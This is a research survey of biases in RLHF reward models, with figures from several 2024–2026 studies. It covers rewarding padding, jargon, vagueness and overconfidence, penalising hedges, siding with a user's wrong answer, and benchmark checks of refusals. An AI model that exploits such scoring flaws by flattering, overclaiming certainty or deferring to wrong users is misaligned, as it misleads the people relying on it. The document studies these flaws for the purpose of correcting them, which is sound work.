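In the first rewrite, GPT-4o removed the opening vowel but also fixed the typos, and fixing the typos raised the score by 2 points. Comparing this rewrite with the original therefore wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score. The second rewrite restores the vowel but not the typos, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the whole set of reviews, the double rewrite kept giving an effect near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimates from both simpler methods drifted further from zero.

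The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes whether it is adding the feature or removing it. The second is that those changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. A rewriter that fixes typos in both directions meets the first assumption, but one that lengthens a reply when adding the feature and shortens it when removing the feature violates it.

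When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, length, complexity and helpfulness had much smaller effects than simple averages implied, and positive sentiment had a larger one. They concluded that much of the reported "length bias" may come from flawed comparisons. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was designed to fix an earlier model's biases, including a bias toward length. By the double-rewrite measure, it reduced the length bias less than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

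### Features that people and reward models judge differently

A counterfactual pair shows what changes the score, but not whether people would respond to the change the same way. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, asked people to judge the pairs as well. They studied five features common in language model text: padding, list formatting, technical jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. In an example of vagueness, for a question about the benefits of exercise, the specific reply says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being."

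For each feature, the researchers made double-rewritten pairs for 100 questions and collected three human judgments on each pair. They scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. They then calculated skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. They also calculated miscalibration, the share in which the reward model's choice conflicts with the human majority.

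| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About the same |
| Padding | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattering agreement | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |

On average, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness and lowest for lists, at about 13%. These rates partly reflect how often the models and the people each chose the reply with the feature. If both had chosen independently, at the rates in the table, their choices would have conflicted in 49% of the jargon pairs. The models' choices therefore gave almost no information about which jargon-filled replies people would accept. For lists, independent choices would have conflicted in only 19% of pairs, because the models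 and the people almost always chose the list.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices made by people and by reward models. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked these features overall, and +0.36 for the reward models, which gave higher scores to responses with more of them.

Some of the conflict comes from noise in the human verdicts. The paper's agreement rates imply that all three people agreed on only about 16% of the padding pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs, after excluding ties and three-way splits. Where people split two to one, another three people could easily have produced the opposite majority. Agreement was highest for vagueness, but the three judges for those pairs were the researchers themselves, because the questions were about language processing research and required expertise.

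The researchers also had three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pick the better reply in each pair. These AI judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Training a reward model on the choices of judges like these, instead of people's, could therefore make it more sycophantic.

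### Where the preferences came from

To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one of the two replies used a list, that reply was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to predict the choice from both features, and then give them too much weight when two replies are otherwise the same.

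The paper describes these labels as human preferences, but Skywork combines several datasets and the paper doesn't say what share of the labels came from people. The 65.5% may therefore partly reflect labels supplied by a model, rather than only people's taste for lists. For the same reason, the contrast between −0.12 and +0.36 could arise either because the reward models amplified a weak human preference or because they learned from labels that didn't come from people.

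The researchers then tried to remove the preferences by retraining. They took comparisons in which neither reply had a given feature and added it only to the rejected reply. If the feature raises a reply's score by b points, this edit narrows the chosen reply's lead by b, and training can restore the lead by reducing b. They used 500 to 1,000 of these edited pairs for each feature.

Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while the reward models' results on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness (22.7 percentage points) and jargon (17.0 points) were clearly larger than chance. Conflict over padding fell by 3.4 points, and conflict over lists and flattery rose by about 4 points each, but these three changes were within the margin of error.

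In the new pairs, the reply with the added feature is always the rejected one, so the reward model learns to penalise the feature even where it would help. Penalising lists is a mistake, because people liked them. The reward models already chose flattering replies less often than people did, and retraining widened the gap. That is an error if the goal is to match people's choices, but it could be an improvement if the goal is an assistant that doesn't flatter.

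### Length bias can reverse

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers, so they could use correctness rather than a human majority to decide which reply should score higher. Four of the models were recent and among the best available. The fifth was an older model they call DeBERTa, after the language model it was built on.

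The test for length bias used three solutions to each school math problem: a correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. Padding doesn't make a solution wrong, so it shouldn't change how often the correct solution beats the incorrect one. The table shows the results, along with those for hedging and agreement, which later paragraphs explain.

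| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
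| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, but it usually scored the correct solution higher when that solution was much longer. The four newer models showed the opposite bias. Padding made them 7.5 to 25 points less likely to score the correct solution higher. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long replies.

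Yet in the more varied RewardBench 2, the same four models still tended to give longer replies higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Both results can be true because longer replies in a varied collection often contain more useful content, while the padded solutions contained only extra words. A developer who looked only at the correlation would probably try to penalize length further and make the reversed bias worse. It's reasonable for a reward model to lower the score for padding, but not so much that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one.

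### Hedges and stated confidence

Raters and reward models had marked down hedged replies before these tests. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave the DeBERTa reward model questions about capital cities and replies built from 30 phrases that language models commonly use. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. Emphasis also lowered the score, so the reward model didn't favor confident language as such.

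In DeBERTa's training data, hedged text was also chosen less often, but only slightly. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and in direct comparisons, hedged text won 9% less often than plain text. The average score for plain replies was 5.89 points higher than for hedged ones, which under the Bradley–Terry model would mean that the plain reply wins more than 99% of the time. As with jargon, the pattern is much stronger in the scores than in the labels. Here too, some labels were synthetic, and raters who rejected hedged text may have had other reasons.

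Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects the score. They added a line to each reply giving its confidence from 0 to 10, left the rest of the reply unchanged, and told the reward model how to read the scale. When they compared two copies of the same reply, the one with a confidence of 7 to 10 consistently scored higher than the one with 0 to 3, whether the reply was good or bad. When they attached low confidence to the better reply and high confidence to the worse one, the reward model picked the worse reply much more often than before.

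Their remedy was to train the reward model further on four copies of each comparison, so that stating high confidence raised the score of a chosen reply and lowered the score of a rejected one. After this training, the reward model gave rejected replies higher scores when they stated low confidence. The method needs no answer key because it treats the chosen reply as correct. If raters chose a persuasive falsehood, the method would therefore teach the reward model to score that falsehood higher when it was stated confidently.

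Fein and colleagues used a more natural hedge, opening the reply with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Adding this only to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five reward models. Accuracy for Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, fell from about 73% to 46%, so a hedged correct answer lost to a plain wrong one in more than half of cases.

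DeBERTa had the smallest penalty of the five, even though Zhou and colleagues had found a large gap in its scores. Its accuracy was already close to chance, so it had less room to fall, but the comparison provides no evidence that newer reward models penalize hedging less.

The reward models also tended to penalise hedging in wrong answers, even though the hedge would warn the user. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged one in at least 90% of cases on each of four question sets. The one clear exception among the 20 combinations of reward model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on questions with especially plausible wrong answers, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

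### When a hedge should cost points

Some penalty for hedging is justified. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model able to answer the question should rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. A hedge should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise that of a wrong one.

A trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran helps explain why. Players saw a question and the opening words of an AI system's answer, then decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain and emphatic answers about 90% of the time, and looked up hedged ones about 90% of the time. People evidently take an unhedged answer as confident.

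In later rounds of the study, relying on a correct answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1 point, and looking it up earned nothing. Suppose an answer is correct with probability p, and players keep relying on plain answers 90% of the time and hedged ones 10% of the time. Their expected scores are then

plain answer: 0.9 × (2p − 1)
hedged answer: 0.1 × (2p − 1)

If the answer has a 90% chance of being right, the plain version earns 0.72 points on average and the hedged version earns 0.08. If it has a 30% chance, the plain version loses 0.36 points on average and the hedged version loses 0.04. The plain version is better whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. If relying on a wrong answer lost 4 points, the plain version would be better only when the chance of being right was above 80%.

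The right penalty for hedging depends on how likely the answer is to be correct and how much harm an error would do. A frightened traveller who asks whether an airliner can fly on one engine gains nothing from a hedge, because it is well established that it can. But if the traveller asks whether tonight's flight will leave on time, a plain yes could do harm. A fixed penalty would suit a policy that is nearly always right, but it would also make that policy less likely to flag the answers it is likely to get wrong.

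Overconfidence can also have lasting effects. In one version of the game, the system gave five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In the later rounds, when its confidence was reliable again, players made the right decision 86% of the time. Players who had seen five hedged correct answers made the right decision 98% of the time in those rounds. Each group had only 25 people, and a real user with something at stake might recover faster or slower.

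These tests add bare expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure," so they can't show how a reward model would score caution that tells the user what to check. An example is a reply that says the answer depends on the airline's rebooking policy.

### Agreement with the user and familiar style

To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues changed the prompt and kept the answers the same. They added a line in which the user suggests an answer, and used only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without that line. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored it above the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases.

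Deference explains only part of this. When the user suggested the correct answer, DeBERTa scored it highest only 60% of the time, down from every time without the suggestion, so its scores evidently changed for reasons other than agreement with the user. Deference better explains the results for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the user's answer 99.6% of the time when it was correct and 58% of the time when it was wrong.

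The researchers also tested whether reward models respond to the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how probable a reply was under that model compared with the other nine, then correlated this with the reply's score. The correlations were weak on average, around 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The researchers didn't rewrite any replies for this test, so the replies that resembled that model's writing may have scored higher because they were better. A reward model might also favor text that resembles its own base model's writing, but this could explain only part of the pattern, since DeBERTa showed it too.

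### Subtracting a feature from the score

Retraining a reward model takes new data and may alter other preferences. Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal state, the long list of numbers from which its last layer calculates the score. They collected these states for pairs of replies with and without a hedge, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents hedging. They call it a linear probe. To correct the score of a new reply with internal state h, they removed the part of the state that lies along p:

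h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far the state extends along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of this to remove, with 1 meaning all. Suppose p · h is 3 for a hedged reply and the last layer subtracts 0.8 points for each unit along p. Hedging then lowers the reply's score by 2.4 points, and setting α to 1 restores them. The correction also removes anything else the reward model represents along that direction.

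For hedging, the correction reduced the average accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged from 22.6 points to around zero. The corrected reward models also came closer to the ideal ranking. When they had ranked the correct answer higher, they still scored its plain version above its hedged version more than half the time. When they had ranked a wrong answer higher, they scored the hedged version of the correct answer above its plain version in 18 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set. Under the large penalty, they had almost always scored the plain version higher in both cases.

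The length correction reduced both kinds of bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, similar to its near-chance accuracy on short solutions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one percentage point with either correction.

Fully removing a feature's direction can make a reward model worse. Removing the directions for stated confidence (low, medium or high) raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B had already learned something useful about when confidence is appropriate, and the correction removed it along with the bias.

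The correction for sycophancy failed for the same reason. On multiple-choice math questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B would otherwise get wrong, it accepted a user's correct suggestion 96.3% of the time before the correction and 27.6% afterwards. On questions it would otherwise get right, it accepted a user's wrong answer more often than before. Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted fewer wrong suggestions on some question sets, but it also accepted correct ones much less often.

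In some reward models, a simple linear classifier could distinguish hedged from plain replies almost perfectly, and removing one direction from the model's internal representations reduced its accuracy to near chance. Such a classifier was much worse at distinguishing agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, in some cases no better than chance. These replies differ only in whether the user is right, so a correction for sycophancy has to use the reward model's knowledge of the answer, which a single direction for agreement doesn't contain.

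### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Even a successful correction can push the model being trained toward a different shortcut. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, with a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its replies. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty produced neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy.

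One likely reason is that hedges take up words, so a policy rewarded for brevity can drop them. If the reward model also gives hedged answers lower scores, dropping hedges raises the score in two ways, which a test of length alone would not detect.

Lamparth and colleagues proved more generally that a developer who checks a correction only on a fixed set of replies can't tell whether it removed a bias, moved it to another feature, or made the replies worse. This is true even if the developer knows the true quality of every reply in the set, because the policy will write different ones. To distinguish these outcomes, developers have to measure several features at once in the replies a policy produces under the corrected score. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting these biases reported enough to distinguish them. When they re-examined the linear-probe correction for length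 by using it to pick the best of many replies, the results improved for four of the five reward models and got worse for the fifth.

### Warmth and emotional distance

No published test seems to have changed only the warmth or emotional distance of a reply and measured the effect on a reward model's score. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) varies warmth in steps, but in a chatbot's instructions and training data. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses controlled rewrites of seven features to correct reward models, drawing on earlier work on length, formatting, confidence and agreement.

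The closest evidence comes from the flattery pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make one version of a reply more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, and another less agreeable by removing such wording. People chose the validating version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often, so the models showed no strong general preference for detachment. But the users in those prompts were stating opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, and validating an opinion is different from comforting someone who is frightened at a departure gate.

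*RewardExplainer* (2026) can find a reward model's preference for a feature without listing that feature in advance. It generates possible explanations for the scores of real response pairs, tests them with counterfactual rewrites, and discards those that fail. It found six likely biases from 50 pairs scored by one reward model.

A direct test of warmth would have to control for length. Sympathy takes words, so rewriting the reply to the traveller to be warmer will usually make it longer, and rewriting it to be cooler will make it shorter. Rewriting twice wouldn't cancel this difference, because the change in length depends on the direction of the rewrite. Researchers could compare the warm reply with an equally long cool one that adds no information. They would also need to test the same replies with a calm traveller who is curious about engines. If sympathy raised the score equally in both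 cases, the reward model would be responding to the wording and not to the traveller's fear.

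## What a reward model takes from its base model

A sympathetic opening could raise the score because raters liked sympathy, or because the language model inside the reward model already associated sympathy with good answers. The layer that developers add to that language model calculates the score from its internal state:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the internal state at the end of reply y to prompt x, and u is the added layer. In a model with 8 billion parameters, only a few thousand belong to u. The rest start preference training with values learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains.

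In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed how this design spreads the effect of a rater's choice to other replies. When training raises the score of one reply, it mainly affects other replies that produce similar internal states in the model, even if they use different words. If the base model represented sympathetic openings much as it represents padding, raters who rejected padded replies would also lower the scores of sympathetic ones, at least until the data contained enough comparisons to separate the two.

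The choice of base model affects accuracy, too. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same preference data. Replacing Meta's Llama 3, the most common choice, with the best model of similar size improved results on RewardBench by 3% to 14%. The base model's earlier training also mattered. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 straight after pretraining got 64.7% of the safety comparisons right, while one built on an instruction-tuned version got 84.9%. Much of the second model's ability to recognise a safe reply therefore came from the example answers used in instruction tuning, not from the raters' choices.

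### Scoring every one-word answer

Two equally accurate reward models can still favor different things. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in ten leading open reward models. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Six of the models were built on Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and four on Google's Gemma 2, which has 256,000.

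One developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs, profanities and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

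Considered alone, the base model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how closely the rankings of all ten models agreed. But three of the four Gemma-based models were also the largest and ranked among the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard. When the researchers analysed base model, developer, size and leaderboard position together, leaderboard position explained most of the pattern. The base model's contribution was small and statistically uncertain, so the comparison did not establish where the differences came from.

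More common words tended to score higher in all ten reward models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, in eight when it asked for the "greatest" and in seven when it asked for the "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of the effect. After Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, the effect appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect that the probabilities the base model assigns to words affect the score. Raters could also be responsible, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that human preference data itself favors familiar text.

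### Best, worst and noncommittal answers

Rewording the question changed the precision of the scores as well as the order of the answers. When the prompt asked for the best thing, scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal. The scores seem to be most precise among suitable answers and least precise among unsuitable ones, where a developer needs precision to separate a slightly harmful reply from a very harmful one.

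Some words scored well as both the best and the worst thing, including "depends" and "impossible", the closest one-word equivalents of a noncommittal reply or a refusal. To study longer answers, the researchers ran a search that repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the score that the small Gemma-based model gave. For the worst thing ever, the search produced broken phrases about a question that people debate and cannot measure, even when it started from a meaningless row of x's. For the best thing ever, it produced a cheerful string about authentic love from the same starting point. That string scored 9.7, and one saying that no universal best thing exists scored 9.3.

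In these searches, noncommittal answers had their clearest advantage where a direct answer would have been unpleasant. This is a narrower tendency than favoring neutral answers in general, and the evidence for it is a handful of searches on one reward model.

### Comparison with people's rankings

For an independent standard, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where people see two things, such as sliced bread and a bike lane, and choose which to rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items. The researchers had the ten reward models score the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

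They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.29 between a reward model and people, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, this means a reward model ordered about 65% of pairs the way people did, while two reward models agreed on about 78%.

| Item | People's rank | Reward models' average rank |
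|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Some of these gaps come from the task. The site's users are volunteers who may not represent the public, and they see pictures. Asking which item should "rank higher" also differs from asking which is "greatest". And it's unclear why sexual activity should be a good answer from a chatbot, even if people rank it highly.

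The low scores for identity groups are harder to excuse. In the one-word test, ordinary terms for some minorities scored near the bottom, alongside slurs. When the researchers searched for low-scoring strings, they also found the name of one religious group as an answer for both the greatest and the worst thing. This suggests that the reward model penalises any mention of the group, whatever the answer implies about it. Christian and colleagues think that these terms appear disproportionately in the unsafe replies that raters reject, so harmlessness training lowers the scores of the words themselves. If so, the penalty comes from the preference data and not from the base model. The researchers couldn't check this because developers document their training data poorly.

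### Tracing a difference to pretraining

In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the base model from those of the preference data. They used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value: agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). They scored these words with ten leading reward models based on Llama or Gemma, using 54 versions of a prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

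When words were scored as answers naming the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a general preference for certain words. The differences were of medium size, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens in Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. In Llama-based models, communion words still outnumbered agency words, by an average of 3.7 to 2.3.

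A second word list, covering five moral themes, gave less clear results. For both kinds of question, Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, which is hard to interpret as a view about authority.

The researchers then looked at the language models before they became reward models. When naming the best thing, Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively higher probability to agency words, and Gemma 2 2B gave relatively higher probability to communion words. This was true of both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

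They also calculated what reward would turn one model into the other. The formula for the best policy under RLHF, π₀ · exp(r / β) / Z, also works in reverse. For any two language models π₁ and π₂, the reward that would turn π₁ into π₂ is

r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every reply to a prompt. Used directly, this gives huge values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore dropped the constants and multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20%. The weighted score is 0.4 × ln(0.2 / 0.6) = −0.44. A code fragment with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama has a log ratio of 6.9, but its weighted score is practically zero.

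When they applied this to the actual models, out of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. All 21 comparisons used the same question, so they are strong evidence about these two words but weaker evidence about values in general.

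### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings, to see whether raters' choices could remove the difference. With the 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". But the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, before it had closed.

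The quantity of data mattered more than its source. With a different dataset, the researchers trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons, and the Llama- and Gemma-based models came close together only after roughly 100,000. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, which favored communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, remained apart from the others even after 106,000. On the Skywork data, its distance from them didn't shrink at all.

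Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too. The study trained its own reward models with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Updating every weight might have removed more of the difference, but the study didn't test this.

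These results fit the theory that comparisons only partly determine a reward model's scores. Raters rarely compare "freedom" with "love", so the preference data hardly constrain the scores for those words, which then depend largely on the base model's associations. Those associations presumably matter less on questions that thousands of comparisons cover directly, such as whether a list is better than a paragraph.

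The choice of base model also matters for language models trained on preferences. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a psychological model of polite speech to track how language models balance competing aims during this training. The balance shifted most early on, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback data or training method.

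### From one word to a full reply

Scoring single tokens has an advantage over other tests because it covers every possible answer, so the results don't depend on which replies the researchers sampled. The difference in agency and communion also held across many wordings of the prompt.

But reward models learn from full replies, so a single word is an unusual input for them. A word also has no tone. A reward model that scores "love" highest may still score the matter-of-fact reply to the frightened traveller above the warm one, because naming a value is different from expressing it in a reply. Both studies tested which answers reward models score highly, but not how the manner of an answer affects its score. The longer strings from the token-swapping search show what would raise the score in principle, but they were mostly ungrammatical and unlike anything a chatbot normally writes. For ordinary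 replies, the nearest evidence of inheritance is Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models score the writing style of particular language models higher, but those higher scores could partly reflect better replies.

### What the internal state contains

Researchers can study full replies by probing. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier on its internal state h to predict labels for six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the classifier succeeds on a dimension, h contains information about that dimension.

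On the easier version of the test, classifiers for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had no reward model training, averaged 75.2% accuracy. Classifiers for four reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 78% to 81%. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively, but the gain over the Instruct model is only about 3 to 6 points.

The 75.2% average may also be little better than guessing the most common label every time. Two reward models that one developer built on different base models had nearly identical results on all six dimensions, including exactly 82.2% each on verbosity, where most replies carry the same label. Their classifiers were probably doing this kind of guessing, and their results average about 74%.

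Harmlessness is the exception because its labels are almost evenly split, with an apparent guessing rate of 54.5%. Gemma 2 2B, with no preference training, reached 68.7% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 80.4%, while the four Llama-based reward models reached 87% to 91%. Preference training improved a distinction that was already largely present. Meta had already trained the Instruct model on preference data, so some of that 80.4% may still reflect earlier raters' preferences.

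A classifier can succeed even if the score doesn't use the information it detects. Huo and colleagues tried to get closer to what the score uses by grouping the internal states of labelled replies and measuring how far a new reply lay from the nearest group. They treated the scores of distant replies as unreliable and left those replies out when training a language model. This raised the model's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, whereas leaving out the same number of replies at random lowered it to 54.3%. The distance therefore helps indicate when to trust a score, but not which dimension produced it.

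None of the six dimensions is warmth or emotional distance. Researchers could test whether a bias toward a warm or cool tone comes from the raters or the base model by training reward models from several base models on the same comparisons, then scoring warm and cool versions of the reply to the traveller. If the warm version scored 1 point higher than the cool one with one base model and lower with another, the raters could not account for the difference.

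## How preference compares with correctness and expert verdicts

Researchers can test whether the replies a reward model scores highly are better by some outside standard, regardless of whether the model's leanings come from its raters or its base model. In mathematics, that standard can be a correct answer. For a short story, the closest equivalent may be an experienced editor's choice.

### Benchmarks with a known right answer

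*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished requests from real chatbot users. In all but one category, each prompt has one right reply and three wrong ones, so scoring at random would rank the right one first 25% of the time.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 86.5% for an experimental 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table compares this model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that Malik and colleagues used as a judge.

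| Category | What makes a reply wrong | Skywork (experimental) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Factual errors, according to two language models | 87.9 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics | A wrong answer, checked by hand | 83.1 | 89.8 |
| Precise instructions | Breaking a rule such as "Answer without the letter u", checked by a program | 67.8 | 61.9 |
| Safety | Complying with a request the model should decline | 97.3 | 88.1 |
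| Focus | Answering a slightly different request | 99.2 | 80.5 |
| Ties | Not being one of several right answers | 83.9 | 81.1 |
| Average | | 86.5 | 79.5 |

These 2025 results were still competitive in 2026. *Skill-RM* (2026), in which a language model judges replies by several kinds of criteria, reached 85.0% in June. Judges built on newer general-purpose models may do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

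The safety score measures caution less well than it seems to. Each safety item has one reply that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always favored refusals would do very well. The reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on unedited Arena votes tended to disfavor refusals.

The ties category includes questions such as naming a color of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets more credit if the right answers' scores are close together. By that standard, a large gap between the scores of the two replies to the frightened traveller would be arbitrary, since both state the same true fact, but the traveller might well find one reply much better than the other.

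*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, tests whether style can outweigh correctness in a reward model's scores. GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong replies to the 1,327 prompts, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognising the stronger model's writing. Each reply comes in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with headings and lists. The benchmark compares every right version with every wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt, and random scores would pick the right reply half the time. A comparison is "easy" when the right reply has the more elaborate style, "normal" when the styles match and "hard" when the wrong reply is more elaborate.

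In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy made wrong by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong explanation got 4.66.

The best reward model of 2024 got 89.0% of easy comparisons right but only 46.6% of hard ones. On hard mathematics comparisons it got 28.4% right, so it usually scored a wrong solution in a more elaborate style above the correct one. The experimental Skywork model got 97.6% of easy comparisons and 93.5% of hard ones right. Its average of 96.0% was still the highest in the comparison that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reprinted in September.

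A model can score well on hard comparisons and still be influenced by style. SOLAR, one of the models that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested, got 69.4% of the hard comparisons right but only 57.5% of the easy ones, which suggests a bias toward plain replies. Their benchmark varies only length and layout, and neither it nor RewardBench 2 tests for the penalty on hedging that Fein and colleagues found.

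RM-Bench checks for excessive caution. Of its 441 safety prompts, 157 sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these prompts, the wrong reply is a refusal. A reward model that always favored refusing would get at most 64% of the safety prompts right. The best model of 2024 got 95.7%, so it was not simply rewarding refusals.

### Correct answers and human winners

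Some tests measure agreement with human preferences separately from correctness. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used a pair of such tests introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). The correctness test uses tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics, science questions and code. The experimental Skywork model scored 79.8 on human preferences and 87.2 on correctness.

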